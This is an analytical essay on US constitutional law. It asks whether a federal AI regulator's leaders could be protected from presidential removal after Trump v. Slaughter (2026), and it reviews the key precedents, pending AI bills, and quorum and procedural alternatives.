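# An Independent US Federal AI Agency and the President's Removal Power

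## What removal protection is and which AI proposals relied on it

In the United States, an independent agency is a federal agency whose leaders the President may dismiss only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty, and not over policy disagreements. Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, Congress cannot give that protection to the leaders of an ordinary AI regulator. It can still limit the President's influence in other ways, for example by setting how many votes a commission needs to act or by having accredited private bodies test AI systems.

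When Congress creates a federal agency, it sets out in a statute what the agency may do and who leads it. A department such as Commerce or Energy has a single secretary, whom the President can dismiss for any reason or none, which lawyers call at-will removal. For agencies that regulate particular industries or practices, Congress has often protected the leaders from dismissal. By 2026, dozens of agencies had commissioners or board members with this protection, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent in *Slaughter*. Many people who wanted a new AI regulator, but did not want the White House deciding which company's model could go on sale, proposed the same protection for its leaders.

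### How Congress built an independent agency

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, is the standard example. Five commissioners, each serving a seven-year term, run it by vote. The President nominates them, the Senate must confirm them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The FTC's statute let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction known as for-cause protection.

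The Senate must confirm each member, so the President does not choose them alone. The party limit keeps at least two seats for people outside the President's party. Because the terms end in different years, a President who serves four years can expect just under three of the five seats to open on schedule (4 × 5/7 ≈ 2.9). That is enough to change the majority, but only gradually. The other rules depend on for-cause protection. Without it, a seven-year term is only an upper limit, and a President can dismiss the minority members and nominate nobody to replace them. In 1789 James Madison proposed a term of this weaker kind for the Comptroller of the Treasury, who would have served for a number of years "unless sooner removed by the President".

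For-cause protection limited a new President's control of the FTC less than its reputation suggests. When President Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. On his first day he named a new chair from among the sitting members, as the statute allowed. The former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, leaving an even split and a vacancy the President could fill with the Senate's consent. A new President could therefore expect a friendly chair at once and a friendly majority within months, without firing anyone. For-cause protection secured the seats of the minority, two commissioners who could keep voting and dissenting in public until their terms ran out.

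Constitutional law also distinguishes two ranks of official. A principal officer is a senior official, such as an agency head, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. An inferior officer also has significant authority but works under a principal officer, and Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head make the appointment. The members of an AI commission would be principal officers, and the head of its testing laboratory would probably be an inferior officer. The case for presidential control has always been strongest for principal officers. In 1833, Justice Joseph Story took it as settled that Congress could not limit the President's removal power, at least where Congress could not give the appointment to someone else, as is the case for principal officers.

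### Myers and Humphrey's Executor

The Constitution contains no rule for removing executive officers other than impeachment. The Supreme Court established a rule in *Myers v. United States* (1926) and an exception to it in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Later arguments about independent agencies start from these two cases.

A statute of 1876 required the President to get the Senate's consent both to appoint a postmaster and to remove one. President Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his back pay. The Supreme Court ruled against him and held the statute invalid. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that Article II of the Constitution gives the President the executive power, which is essentially the power to execute the laws, and a duty to see that they are faithfully executed. Because no President can do this alone,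 he must be free to choose the people who act for him and to remove those for whom he can no longer be responsible.

Taft relied heavily on history. In 1789 the First Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the departments it was creating. Some members thought the Senate had to consent to a dismissal because it had consented to the appointment. Others thought the Constitution left the choice to Congress. Madison's side held that removal was part of the executive power and that Congress could not reduce it. That side persuaded the House to delete a clause making the Secretary of Foreign Affairs "removable by the President", because the clause would have implied that Congress was granting a power the President already had. Taft found no act of Congress at odds with this view for the next 74 years. That changed after the Civil War, when Congress, in its quarrel with President Johnson,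 required the Senate's consent for most dismissals. Congress repealed that law in 1887, but the postmaster statute remained in force.

How much the events of 1789 prove is still disputed. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Sotomayor argued that the House had debated only whether the President had a removal power, not whether Congress could limit it. The majority answered that these were the same question, because if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot limit it. The Court did not have to settle this in *Myers*, where the statute gave the Senate a veto over dismissals rather than listing permitted reasons for them, and the official was Portland's postmaster, not a member of a regulatory commission.

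Nine years later the Court used that leeway in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner appointed by President Hoover, was an outspoken critic of his own agency who once called it "an instrument of oppression". President Roosevelt asked him to resign two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

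The Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. Justice Sutherland, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the President could dismiss "purely executive officers" such as Myers at will, but held that the FTC was outside that class. He reasoned that the FTC helped Congress when it investigated a subject and reported on it, and helped the courts when it advised them on remedies in antitrust cases. When it brought and decided charges of unfair competition, it acted partly "quasi-legislatively", filling in the details of a general standard as a legislature would, and partly "quasi-judicially", applying the standard to a particular company as a judge would. In Sutherland's view, a commissioner therefore exercised "no part of the executive power", so Congress could require a good reason for dismissing him.

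The reasoning is weakest for the last of these activities. An agency that picks a company, accuses it and orders it to change its conduct is enforcing the law, even if its power is called "quasi-legislative" or "quasi-judicial". The U.S. Supreme Court made much the same point in 2026 when it overruled the case, calling the 1935 picture of the FTC "almost fictional". But for ninety years the reasoning was very useful to anyone designing a regulator. Almost everything an AI commission might do could be described in one of these two ways, with testing standards treated as a kind of legislation and a hearing on a developer's licence as a kind of trial.

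### The AI proposals

In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, the Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026) counts an independent federal agency among the most popular proposals for governing AI. His example is the bipartisan framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023, which called for an AI licensing regime under an "independent oversight body". Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year. The phrase "independent oversight body" does not specify how many people would lead the body, how long they would serve or on what grounds they could be removed. But a licensing body decides which companies may go ahead, and protection from the President would have mattered most for those decisions.

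Two Senate bills from the same year proposed commissions to regulate digital platforms generally, with AI as only part of their subject. Senator Michael Bennet sponsored the Digital Platform Commission Act, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham sponsored the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Either commission would have made and enforced rules for private companies. After *Slaughter*, the President could remove the members of such a commission at will, whatever terms or removal clause Congress wrote.

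Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed another model in the bill they introduced in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the bill, describes a "cabinet-level federal agency" with an advisory board of AI experts. It sets no term of office for the agency's head and no limit on dismissal. A cabinet department ordinarily has a secretary who serves at will. On this description, the advisers would give "independent" scientific and technical advice, but the President could fire the person who makes the decisions.

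The Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules, receive companies' plans before development begins and give final approval before a system reaches the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Firms would need a charter from the department to develop or market advanced AI, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The bill's threshold for "advanced" is 10^25 or more training operations. Individuals who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years.

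The bill would also pause advanced AI development at once, until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A President could therefore prolong the pause by delaying nominations, or shorten it by quickly installing a secretary willing to write lenient rules. This may stay hypothetical. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted for the Associated Press that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress that autumn.

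Other bills did not propose independent agencies. *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a Senate bill from the 2023–2024 Congress, would have put that office in the Department of Commerce. A June 2026 House discussion draft, summarised section by section in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office, would keep the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in Commerce. That same month, two weeks before the *Slaughter* decision, a House member introduced a bill for a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. FastDemocracy's *HR 9323* (2026) lists the bill as referred to committee.

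Hawley had moved in this direction before the Court ruled. He introduced a bill in September 2025 that Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes as putting the Department of Energy at the centre of federal AI oversight. Under the text on congress.wiki, the Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme for evaluating advanced systems. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting the developer's obligations under the bill, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The 2023 framework similarly set federal conditions on deployment, but this bill would put a cabinet secretary in charge of the evaluations. *Slaughter* does not affect this design, because the President could already dismiss the secretary at will.

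### The case for and against independence

Supporters of commissions have traditionally begun by arguing that members who stay for seven years can learn a technical field and plan past the next election. For AI, the argument about expertise is weaker than it sounds. Wilf-Townsend points out that agencies have historically struggled to hire scarce technical talent on civil-service pay and to change course quickly when writing a rule takes years. Protection from dismissal solves neither problem. The argument about long-term planning is better, since a safety rule may impose costs this year to prevent an accident that would happen under a later President, if at all.

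Favouritism is the more pressing worry. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and a President who controls their regulator can reward friends, punish critics or trade approvals for favours. Wilf-Townsend cites two episodes from 2026 involving the AI company Anthropic. In February, after Anthropic refused certain contract terms, the Secretary of Defense designated it a supply chain risk, a label that usually applies to foreign entities. A federal court blocked the designation. In June, three days after Anthropic launched its two newest models, the Commerce Secretary ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to them, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the models entirely. Anthropic says the order did not detail the security concern behind it.

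These episodes show that the danger is real, but they are poor evidence that a protected commission would have eliminated it. Both orders came from cabinet departments using defence and export powers, which they would have kept even if an independent AI commission had existed. Wilf-Townsend himself thinks the government is unlikely to give up national security reviews of AI and would be unwise to do so. A commission could have taken over routine testing and approval, leaving fewer occasions for such orders.

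The main argument against independence is that voters can punish bad government only if they know who is responsible for it. The *Slaughter* majority made this argument, drawing on Alexander Hamilton's case for a single executive. Suppose a protected commission approved a model that someone then used in a disastrous cyberattack. Voters could not remove the commissioners, and the President could truthfully say that others had made the decision.

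The majority added that officials independent of the President are still subject to politics, because they tend to depend more on Congress. In support, it quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor, who as a justice joined the dissent in *Slaughter*. The point is serious for AI because Congress writes an agency's budget and can summon its leaders to hearings. A company that could not win over the White House might still influence the agency through a sympathetic congressional committee.

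But the argument about blame also has a gap, because it assumes that voters can see what the responsible person did. If the executive branch cites confidential evidence to declare a model unfit for release, outsiders, including members of Congress, have little way to check the claim. In the June episode, everyone knew who had given the order, but the public still had to choose between evidence the government would not disclose and a rebuttal from the company that stood to lose.

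## How the Supreme Court ended removal protection for commissions, 2020 to 2026

The Supreme Court abandoned *Humphrey's Executor* in stages. Between 2010 and 2021, it left the 1935 decision in place but refused three times to extend it to a new kind of agency. Anyone designing a regulator in those years could still rely on the decision, but for fewer and fewer kinds of agency.

The first refusal came in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), which concerned a board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could remove the board's members, and only for cause. The Court assumed that the President also needed cause to remove an SEC commissioner, which gave the board's members two layers of protection from him. It struck down only the board's layer. On that reasoning, the members of an AI commission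 could still have had for-cause protection, but a regulatory board working under them could not have had it too.

### Seila Law and the commission as the remaining option

The second refusal concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency in 2007 and modelled it on a multi-member commission. The Obama administration also wanted a board, but Congress chose a single director with a five-year term and for-cause protection. The director could write binding rules under 19 statutes, decide cases in-house and seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. In 2017 the bureau demanded documents from Seila Law, a California firm that provided debt-related legal services. The firm refused, arguing that the director's protection from removal was unconstitutional.

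In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firm. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the President may generally remove executive officials at will, and that the Court had recognised only two exceptions, neither of which covered the CFPB's director. One, from *Humphrey's Executor*, covered multi-member expert agencies that "do not wield substantial executive power". The other covered inferior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy or administration, such as the independent counsel in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), who investigated alleged crimes by senior officials.

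Roberts gave two reasons for not adding a third exception. First, Congress had protected an official who ran an agency alone only four times before, and one of those protections lasted just a year during the Civil War. Second, the arrangement conflicted with the structure of the Constitution, which divides power everywhere except in the presidency and makes the President answer to voters. The CFPB's director held great power alone, but nobody had elected her and the President could not dismiss her over policy. Because the director's term was longer than the President's, a President elected in 2028 might never appoint one.

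The Court struck out the removal clause and let the bureau continue. In the part of the opinion on remedies, which only Justices Alito and Kavanaugh joined, Roberts wrote that Congress could still respond in other ways, "for example, converting the CFPB into a multimember agency".

This was less of a promise than it seemed. As the same opinion described it, the exception for commissions did not cover agencies with substantial executive power, and the CFPB had a great deal. The Court also wrote in a footnote that the 1935 view of the FTC "has not withstood the test of time". But the decision left in place the roughly two dozen commissions whose removal clauses closely resembled the CFPB's. An AI regulator that would license models and fine developers could no longer have a protected single director, but a protected commission still had the support of a precedent and an apparent hint of approval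 from the Chief Justice. The two Senate bills of 2023 on digital platforms, one of them Warren's, both proposed a protected commission.

### Collins and the size of an agency's job

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) was a natural test of whether a drafter could keep a protected single director by giving the agency narrower duties. Like the CFPB, it had such a director, but it mainly supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that Congress had chartered. In *Seila Law* the Supreme Court had distinguished the two agencies, partly because the FHFA did not primarily regulate "purely private actors".

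Despite that difference, the Court struck down the FHFA director's removal protection a year later in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), a case brought by shareholders of the two companies. By seven votes to two, it held that "the nature and breadth of an agency's authority is not dispositive", as the law firm Paul, Weiss explained in *Supreme Court Holds FHFA's Structure Is Unconstitutional*. Justice Alito reasoned that courts are poorly placed to rank agencies by the importance of their powers. He therefore ruled out even "modest restrictions" on removing an agency's sole head, Ballotpedia reported.

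Justice Kagan agreed with the result because *Seila Law* was now precedent, but she objected to expanding it. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *What Collins v. Yellen Means for Administrative Law* quotes her point that the at-will rule now covered any agency with a single director, "no matter how much executive power it wields". She thought the expansion was unnecessary because the FHFA had plenty of executive power. Under the expanded rule, narrowing an AI agency's mandate, for example to models that the government buys, would not have made removal protection for a single director lawful.

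### The firings of 2025

*Humphrey's Executor* still protected commissioners when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. He then dismissed dozens of officials from commissions with removal protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). His administration argued that the protections were unconstitutional. Members of at least eight agencies sued.

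District courts reinstated Gwynne Wilcox to the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, and Cathy Harris to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the President, but the full court then reversed the panel, as MeriTalk reported. The majority thought that only the Supreme Court could overrule its own precedent and had not yet done so.

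On 22 May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court granted a stay, an order that suspends a lower court's ruling during an appeal. The Court said the government would probably show that both boards "exercise considerable executive power". It also thought that letting a dismissed official keep using executive power would hurt the government more than wrongly keeping her out of office would hurt her. Justice Kagan dissented with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, and the ABA Journal's *Majority 'favors the president over our precedent'* took its title from her complaint. The order did not formally decide whether the protections were valid, but it meant that a protected official could no longer expect to stay in office while she sued.

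The administration interpreted executive power very broadly. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Deals Blow to Agency Officials Fighting Trump Firings* reports that at an appeals court hearing that month, a Justice Department lawyer could offer only one example of officials who did not exercise substantial executive power, the members of the Administrative Conference of the United States. The conference is an advisory group that neither regulates nor enforces anything.

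In *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025), the Supreme Court applied the *Wilcox* order to three dismissed members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It added that lower courts should follow its interim orders in similar cases, even though such orders do not finally settle the law.

The FTC case was the hardest for the lower courts to treat this way, because *Humphrey's Executor* was about the FTC itself. In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Trump had first nominated Slaughter himself, in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. Bedoya later resigned, which left Slaughter as the only plaintiff.

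She won in the district court. In September the appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, finding that the government had "no likelihood of success" because a precedent directly covered the case. The Supreme Court then suspended the ruling and took the case before the appeals court had fully decided it. The justices heard argument in December 2025 and ruled six to three on 29 June 2026 that the FTC's removal clause was unconstitutional.

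### The majority's argument and the objections to it

Roberts wrote the opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which Kagan and Jackson joined. Roberts begins with the sentence in Article II that vests "the executive Power" in a President. The delegates who drafted the Constitution considered dividing this power among several people or making the President act through a council, as most states did with their governors, but they decided to give it to one person. On this reading, all executive power belongs to the President, and Congress cannot give part of it to someone else.

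Sotomayor accepted that there is only one President, but denied that this settles what his power includes. Impeachment, the only removal procedure in the Constitution, belongs to Congress, and the drafters did not discuss any other. In 1787, "executive power" did not plainly include an unlimited right to dismiss people, since Parliament had often restricted the English Crown's power to remove even senior officers. Sotomayor also cited Alexander Hamilton, one of the strongest advocates of a single executive, who evidently thought it compatible with a limit on dismissals. In *The Federalist*, essays urging ratification, he wrote that the Senate's consent "would be necessary to displace as well as to appoint" an officer.

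The majority replied that by "displace" Hamilton may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 he was describing removal as part of the executive power. The Constitution has no removal clause, but the Supreme Court had pointed out in *Seila Law* that it has no "separation of powers clause" either, and that courts infer that principle from how the document distributes power. This fairly answers the claim that a power must appear in the text to exist, but it is a much weaker answer to the English history, which bears on whether a legislature could limit the power once it existed.

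Roberts's next premise is that officials who carry out the law use the President's power, not their own. Hamilton called them "assistants or deputies" of the chief magistrate. Sotomayor objected that Congress creates their offices and defines their duties, and that the President cannot even appoint principal officers without the Senate. She also rejected the argument from the President's duty to take care that the laws be "faithfully executed". Citing recent work by legal historians, she argued that this phrase came from English documents that limited officials' discretion, so it gave the President an obligation, not an extra power.

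The Court had answered the first of these objections in *Seila Law*, where Roberts argued that the President needs the removal power as a counterweight to Congress's control over an office's salary, duties and existence. That argument explains why a President would want the power, but it doesn't establish that the Constitution gives it to him in a form Congress cannot limit. On that question, the majority relied mainly on history.

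Roberts argued that supervision requires the power to dismiss officials at will, not just for good reason. If the President's assistants "could exercise his power against his wishes", he wrote, the unity of the executive branch would be lost. He quoted President Grant, who had asked Congress what faith an executive could put in "officials forced upon him".

Sotomayor answered that Presidents have many other ways to influence a commission. They usually choose its chair, they shape its budget, and under the old FTC law they could dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duties. The FTC's priorities changed noticeably from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden while its removal clause was in force. She preferred the approach of *Morrison*, where the Court considered whether a restriction prevented the President from doing his constitutional job. That approach also allowed for other values, such as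 continuity and impartial administration.

The dissent has the better evidence about how agencies behave, but the majority identified a real problem with the proposal by Slaughter's lawyers that courts uphold any "reasonable" limit on removal. Roberts replied that Congress could then put the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Commerce and even most of the Department of Justice beyond the President's control. Sotomayor responded that Congress had done nothing of the kind in ninety years under *Humphrey's Executor*, and that courts could step in if it tried to limit the President's control of war or foreign affairs. For most domestic agencies, her answer relies on Congress's restraint, and the majority wanted a rule that did not depend on it.

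### What early practice shows

The majority believed the First Congress had already supplied that rule in 1789, when Madison's side won the debate over dismissing department heads. Roberts noted that Chief Justice Marshall wrote in 1807 that Congress had treated the removal power as fixed in the Constitution. If so, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict the President's power to grant pardons.

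The text Congress passed is much less clear than Madison's position. It only provided for the custody of the department's records if the President removed its secretary. Madison's allies had defended the clause on removal for several days before they persuaded the House to delete it. No version of the bill addressed whether Congress could restrict the grounds for dismissal. Sotomayor quoted Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar broadly sympathetic to the majority, who concluded in 2006 that the First Congress had not denied its own power to limit removals. The majority quoted a 2023 article by Prakash and Aditya Bamzai, but in the quoted sentence they say only that the early statutes implied a constitutional power to remove, which is consistent with Sotomayor's reading.

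In 1835, 46 years after the First Congress debated the removal power, Senators Daniel Webster, Henry Clay and John C. Calhoun, who agreed on little else, all argued that Congress could regulate dismissals. Webster's attempt to legislate failed, and by 1850 he accepted that settled practice had given the power to the President. Roberts took this history as proof that the question was settled, but it is at least as good evidence that leading senators still thought the question open in 1835.

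The dissent's most concrete example from the founding period is the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to stabilise the national debt. Its members were three cabinet secretaries, the Vice President and the Chief Justice. President Washington could dismiss the secretaries at will, but the law he signed also gave a share of executive work to the other two, whom he could not remove from office.

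Roberts replied that the President could still have excluded both men from the commission, even though they would have kept their main jobs. Sotomayor found no evidence that any President had done so, and noted that the President could not have named another Vice President or Chief Justice to fill the empty seat. Her example undermines the claim that early Congresses always insisted on complete presidential control. It is weaker as a model for the FTC, because three of the five members belonged to the President's cabinet and could outvote the other two.

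Sotomayor also cited a board of three commissioners, chosen by the President, that Congress created in 1790 to settle debts between the states and the federal government. Under the law, the commissioners would "continue" in office until July 1792, and it contained no provision on removal. Some historians argue that people at the time understood a fixed term to rule out earlier dismissal. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Court had described a justice of the peace with a five-year term as "not removable at the will of the executive". The majority answered that a justice of the peace in the capital exercised judicial power, and that the 1790 statute did not purport to limit removal. Neither side could cite a founding-era statute that expressly limited the President's grounds for dismissing members of a commission.

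### The FTC's powers and the practice since 1887

The FTC writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. In 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. The Court had classed each of these powers as executive in earlier cases, so Roberts concluded that the commissioners had to be removable at will.

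Sotomayor replied that the FTC of 1935 could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions, so its character had not changed since the Court approved its structure. If Congress had since given it too much power, courts could strike out those powers and keep the removal clause. Her reply weakens any argument that relies on the FTC's growth, but the majority's main claim was that the FTC had exercised executive power all along and that the 1935 Court had been wrong to deny it. Sotomayor did not defend that denial, arguing instead that later cases had allowed protection for some officials whose work was plainly executive.

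Her strongest evidence came from later practice. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways and protected its five members with the same words it later used for the FTC. It gave the same protection to a powerful customs board in 1890 and then to dozens of other bodies, in laws signed by more than a dozen Presidents from both parties. The Court had often given weight to long practice, even when the practice began well after the founding.

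Roberts responded by citing *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Over about fifty years, Congress had written nearly 300 provisions that let it cancel executive decisions without passing a new law, and in *Chadha* the Court ruled this practice unconstitutional despite its popularity. Sotomayor pointed out that those provisions broke explicit rules on how Congress must pass laws, but no explicit rule forbids for-cause protection. The comparison therefore helps the majority only if its reading of Article II is correct. If the text and early history are ambiguous, 140 years of agreement between Congress and the President is unusually good evidence of what the Constitution allows.

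### Precedent and reliance

Courts do not usually overrule a decision just because they would now decide the case differently. The U.S. Supreme Court considered four factors and found that all of them counted against *Humphrey's Executor*: how well it was reasoned, whether it fitted other cases, whether courts could apply it, and who had relied on it. The Court had applied the decision to another commission only once, in 1958, to a body whose only job was to decide compensation claims from the Second World War. Lower-court judges now disagreed about whether the decision covered every commission, only bipartisan ones, or only those closely resembling the FTC of 1935.

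Sotomayor blamed much of this confusion on the Court, particularly its interim orders in 2025. Several of the majority's examples are from that year, but one is from 2024, before any of the orders. She also explained the shortage of cases differently, arguing that the Court had rarely needed to return to the subject because Congress and Presidents understood the rule and followed it.

Roberts and Sotomayor disagreed most sharply over whether Congress's reliance on the 1935 decision was a reason to keep it. Within weeks of that decision, the House had added removal protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, expressly to take advantage of the ruling. Congress later gave large powers to other commissions on the understanding that no President would fully control them. Sotomayor called the reversal a "bait and switch". Roberts replied that Congress had no legitimate interest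 in keeping power that belonged to the President, however long it had held it. He was assuming that the 1935 decision was wrong, but courts consider reliance to decide whether to keep a decision even if it was wrong.

Sotomayor also reminded the majority of the 2020 suggestion that Congress could turn the CFPB into a commission. The three justices who made that suggestion, Roberts, Alito and Kavanaugh, all joined the decision in *Slaughter*. Supporters of an AI commission had an even weaker claim to have relied on the old rule than defenders of existing agencies did, because Congress had never created an AI commission.

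## Ways to limit presidential control without removal protection

Congress can still create an AI commission with five members, staggered terms and a limit of three seats per party, although the president could remove members at will. It can also set the number of votes the commission needs to act and the limits of its authority.

### Quorum and voting rules

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part before a commission can act. Suppose three commissioners belong to the President's party and two to the other party. The table compares three rules, assuming that everyone in office attends and that the President does not replace anyone he fires.

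| Rule | All five serve | President fires one minority member | President fires both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of three, majority vote | The President's three win 3–2 | They win 3–1 | Two of the remaining three can decide |
| Quorum of four, majority vote | They win 3–2 | They win 3–1 | The commission cannot act |
| Four votes needed to act | They need one minority vote | They need the last minority member's vote | The commission cannot act |

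Unless a statute provides otherwise, a majority of a quorum can act for the whole body. The Supreme Court applied this default rule to the FTC in 1967. So under ordinary majority voting, firing the minority makes it easier to act, because the winning side needs only two votes instead of three.

A quorum of four gives the President a reason to keep at least one minority member, but the majority can still outvote that member every time. Requiring four votes to act gives the minority real influence. If the President fires one of the two minority members, the agency can't act without the other's vote.

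The President could try to get around either rule with new appointments. A limit of three seats per party would still let him nominate independents or sympathetic members of the other party for the other two. The Senate would have to confirm them. Bednar and Phillips (2026) found in *Commission Quorums* that the law on acting officials does not cover most commissions, so a President usually cannot fill the seats temporarily.

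Senate confirmation is a much stronger check when the quorum is high, because with a low quorum, a President content with two loyal commissioners needs nothing more from the Senate. The Open Markets Institute's *Congress Fails to Fight as Trump Destroys Independence of Regulatory Agencies* urges senators to stop deferring to nominees and, where the law allows, to block a quorum. Nielson and Walker (2023), in *Congress's Anti-Removal Power*, earlier made a broader case for such tools, which discourage a President from firing people without forbidding it.

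The statute has to set the quorum, because agencies tend to relax their own quorum rules when seats fall empty. Bednar and Phillips studied 76 commissions and found that almost half had no quorum or voting rule in their founding statutes. After President Trump removed all but one board member of the National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, the agency maintained that one person was a quorum.

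Bednar and Phillips also drafted a bipartisan quorum rule, under which a commission has no quorum unless its members include at least two people from different parties. The rule counts all members in office, so members cannot block a vote by staying away. In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Phillips called the idea a "speed-bump" and argued that it is lawful after *Slaughter* because it doesn't protect anyone from being fired. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. But the *Slaughter* majority also wrote that Congress may not "saddle" the President with people he cannot work with, and a rule that shuts an agency down when he fires his opponents is open to that objection. A quorum rule that requires only a minimum number of members, regardless of party, is probably safer.

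The serious drawback of all these rules is that, while they can stop a commission from misusing its power, they also stop it from enforcing the law. A President who dislikes regulation may welcome that. Bednar and Phillips list fifteen commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025. One was the Merit Systems Protection Board, which could not decide federal employees' appeals while the administration was dismissing thousands of employees.

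The damage is worse where federal law also bars the states from acting. Federal labour law displaces state law on many disputes between unions and employers, so when the National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum, no other body could decide some of those disputes. If Congress gave an AI commission a quorum of four and barred states from regulating the same companies, a President could suspend AI regulation nationwide by firing two people.

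### The FTC with two members

Without a fixed quorum, an agency can lower its own, as the FTC did. The FTC's rule used to require a majority of the full commission, or three of five members. *Quorums* (FTC, 2005) changed this to a majority of the members in office and not recused. The agency made the change without seeking public comment, because it concerned only internal procedure. If only two members are in office, they can now act for the commission, and if one of them is recused, the other can act alone.

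The FTC has had only two members since 17 November 2025, when Melissa Holyoak left for a job as a federal prosecutor. Both remaining commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, are Republicans, according to the law firm Steptoe. On 1 July 2026, two days after the *Slaughter* decision, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI. President Trump had ordered the agency to write one in December 2025, in Executive Order 14365 (Inside Privacy, 2026).

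The proposal applies the FTC's general power over "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. The FTC (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI system's answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. It says that Colorado's AI law appears to push companies into such distortions, and that federal law overrides the Colorado law wherever the two conflict. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until 31 July.

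Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected to the proposal on the ground that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, focused on the claim about state law, noting that the FTC Act does not expressly override state laws and that one of its provisions preserves remedies under them. Branch also cited *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), where the Supreme Court held that agencies have no special authority to decide when federal law displaces state law unless Congress grants it.

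The firings of March 2025 appear to have mattered more to the proposal than the Court's opinion in *Slaughter*, although Branch treats the proposal as an early sign of how that ruling will change the FTC. The President gave the order six months before the ruling, when the commission had already lost its Democrats. If Slaughter and Bedoya had kept their seats, Holyoak's departure would have left a 2–2 split, enough to stop the statement until the President filled the vacancy. The commission could then have passed it 3–2 with a third Republican. A four-vote requirement would have prevented that unless a Democrat agreed.

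The same two commissioners also show how a small body can fail to act. In August 2026 they disagreed about IonQ's purchase of the chipmaker SkyWater Technology. Ferguson wanted a settlement that guaranteed competitors access to SkyWater's chips, while Meador thought the deal was harmless or good for competition. Brown (2026), in *US FTC Republicans' split highlights risks of two-member commission*, noted that such a split can let a merger through without a remedy.

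An AI statute therefore has to settle what happens when the commission does nothing. If a developer may release a model unless the commission objects, a deadlock lets the release go ahead. If the developer needs a licence first, a deadlock keeps the model off the market. Supporters of strict regulation might prefer a licence requirement, but it would let a President hold up a disfavoured company's product by firing commissioners.

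Senator Curtis's *Federal Trade Commission Governance Reform Act* (2026), introduced on 28 July, would require a quorum of three commissioners for rules, policy statements and other general policy, but not for individual enforcement cases. This exception limits the harm from vacancies, since the agency could still pursue a company that broke existing rules. But three members of the President's own party would satisfy the quorum, and the bill would not take effect until the next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029.

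### Procedures, courts and the White House

Besides voting rules, procedural rules can restrain commissioners by letting outsiders challenge their decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must usually publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision when it writes a binding rule. Courts can strike down a rule that lacks a reasoned explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Secretary, whom the President could fire at will, from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason he gave was contrived. An AI company that suspected political retaliation could make the same argument against a commission.

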